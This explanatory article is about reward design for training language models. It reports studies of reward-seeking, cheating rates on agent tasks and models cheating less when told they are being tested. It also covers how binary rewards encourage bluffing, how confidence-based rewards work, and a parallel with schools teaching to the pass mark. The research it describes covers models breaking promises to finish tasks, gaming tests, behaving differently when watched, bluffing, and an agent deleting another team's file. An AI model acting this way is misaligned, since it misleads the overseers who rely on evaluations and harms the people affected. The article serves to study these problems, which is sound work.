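A model may also do the right thing only because it expects the grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They define it as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

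To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the preferences were swapped. The researchers always made the two preferences conflict because changing only the grader's might have led the model to infer that its users wanted the same thing.

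Both copies then received a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise at two points in the training of OpenAI's o3.

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On a set of short Python tasks, the method also correctly identified whether researchers had trained each model to please the grader, the user or the company. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on when the question was a harmless one of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use.

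The checkpoints came from a single training run and had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also didn't vary the scoring rule. The evidence for a link with cheating is more direct. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

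### Do newer models cheat less?

News stories in December 2026 reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker shows how often finished models cheat, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured what the cheating depends on.

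GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but it can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

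These results show that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often. But the role of the scoring rule is unclear, because the tracker compares finished models that differ in far more than their rewards.

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and later withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that rarely cheats on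 a known benchmark will cheat as rarely in ordinary use.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Even with a perfect answer key and no way to cheat, a binary reward encourages guessing, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this kind of scoring teaches models to bluff.

The researchers prove that under a binary grader, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than declining, however unsure the model is. Such a grader gives 1 to at least one real answer and 0 to every way of declining. The possible answers' chances of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance above zero. They also surveyed the benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

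The remedy resembles the penalties for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores $a$ and a wrong answer scores $-c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - (1-p)c > a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

Giving 0.5 points for "I don't know" raises the confidence threshold for answering from zero to 50%, and so does subtracting 1 point for a wrong answer. The two rules are equivalent under GRPO. The first scores a correct answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer as 1, 0.5 and 0, the second scores them as 1, 0 and −1, and GRPO's rescaling turns both into identical advantages. To make a model answer only when it is more than 90% sure, the second rule would have to subtract 9 points for a wrong answer.

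The effect on training is visible in a single group of answers. Suppose a model answers a factual question eight times. It says "I don't know" four times and guesses four times, and one guess happens to be right.

| Answer | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, with 0.3 for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess (1) | +2.65 | +2.36 |
| "I don't know" (4) | −0.38 | +0.08 |
| Wrong guess (3) | −0.38 | −0.90 |

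Under the binary reward, one lucky guess makes all four honest answers less likely. If "I don't know" gets a reward of 0.3, the guesses have a negative advantage on average, because only 25% of them were right, below the 30% threshold.

### Credit for admitting doubt

Giving credit for "I don't know" offers the model a safe alternative to attempting the problem. If it earns 0.3 and the model can solve a type of problem 20% of the time, training will favour giving up, even if practice would have raised the success rate to 60%. The rule suits questions of fact, where a model that doesn't know a date can't work it out by trying harder, but it is much less suited to skills the model is still learning.

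Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a way round this. Their model gives an answer along with its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. The reward combines a binary score with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
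|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's stated confidence, from almost nothing at low confidence to nearly as much as a right answer earns at high confidence. As with the quadratic rule for exams, a model scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly. If it is right with probability $p$ and states $q = p$, its average score is $p^2$.

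Because $p^2$ is above zero whenever $p$ is, a real attempt always gets a higher reward than giving up, and getting better at the task always raises the reward. The binary part is essential for this, because with the Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

According to Damani and colleagues, training with a binary reward often makes a model's confidence less accurate and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of questions. Their reward made the stated confidence more reliable without reducing accuracy. Weighting several answers to the same question by their stated confidence also improved results. So credit between 0 and 1 can improve on a binary reward when it depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. Credit for partly correct answers rewards something different, so these results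 are little evidence for or against it.

### Pupils near the pass mark

All-or-nothing scoring can also determine which tasks a model learns from. Economists have studied a similar effect in schools that governments judge by how many pupils reach a pass mark. Such a school gains nothing from helping a pupil who will fail anyway or one who will pass without help.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools before and after two reforms of this kind, a district one in 1996 and a federal one in 2002. They compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils with similar starting scores. Reading and maths results rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers had shifted their attention to pupils near the current mark. This evidence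 is indirect, since the researchers observed test scores, not how teachers spent their time.

A binary reward has a similar effect on tasks, because the model learns most from those it solves about half the time. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts in a group succeed, the positive advantages under GRPO add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For a group of 16, the sum is 8 when half the attempts succeed, 3.9 when one or fifteen do, and zero when all or none do.

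The parallel between tasks and pupils is imperfect. Ignoring a task that the model always solves does little harm, but ignoring a strong pupil does more, because that pupil still has plenty to learn. Training on other tasks may also bring a task that the model never solves within reach, as training on related puzzles did for the pattern puzzles in Manufactoria. The skills that other pupils gain don't transfer to a weak pupil. But when no easier task teaches the missing skill, the hardest tasks stay out of reach under a binary reward, for much the same reason that the weakest pupils in Chicago made no progress.

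### What better tests would fix

All-or-nothing scoring therefore introduces its own distortions. It encourages models to bluff and teaches them little from the hardest tasks, whereas partial credit can favour safe answers. Both methods give full marks to wrong programs that pass every test.

Better tests would remove most of those false passes. They would also reduce cheating on tasks where faulty tests reject honest solutions, and they would help a pass-rate reward rank failed programs more sensibly. Stopping an agent from interfering with the grading also requires a secure environment. Rogero reports general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces cheating, but also that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks.

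Bluffing would remain, because it happens even when the answer key is perfect. Reward-seeking would also remain, because a model that tracks the grader does well on good tests too. The safe-answer problem would shrink only if the tests gave safe answers less credit.

Better tests would also make a binary reward harder to learn from. In the example at the start, going from ten tests to a hundred cuts the share of full passes that come from wrong programs from 86% to 6%. But it also cuts the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains any full pass, from 69% to 16%. A designer who improves the tests may therefore find that the model has stopped learning, and may need partial credit more than before.
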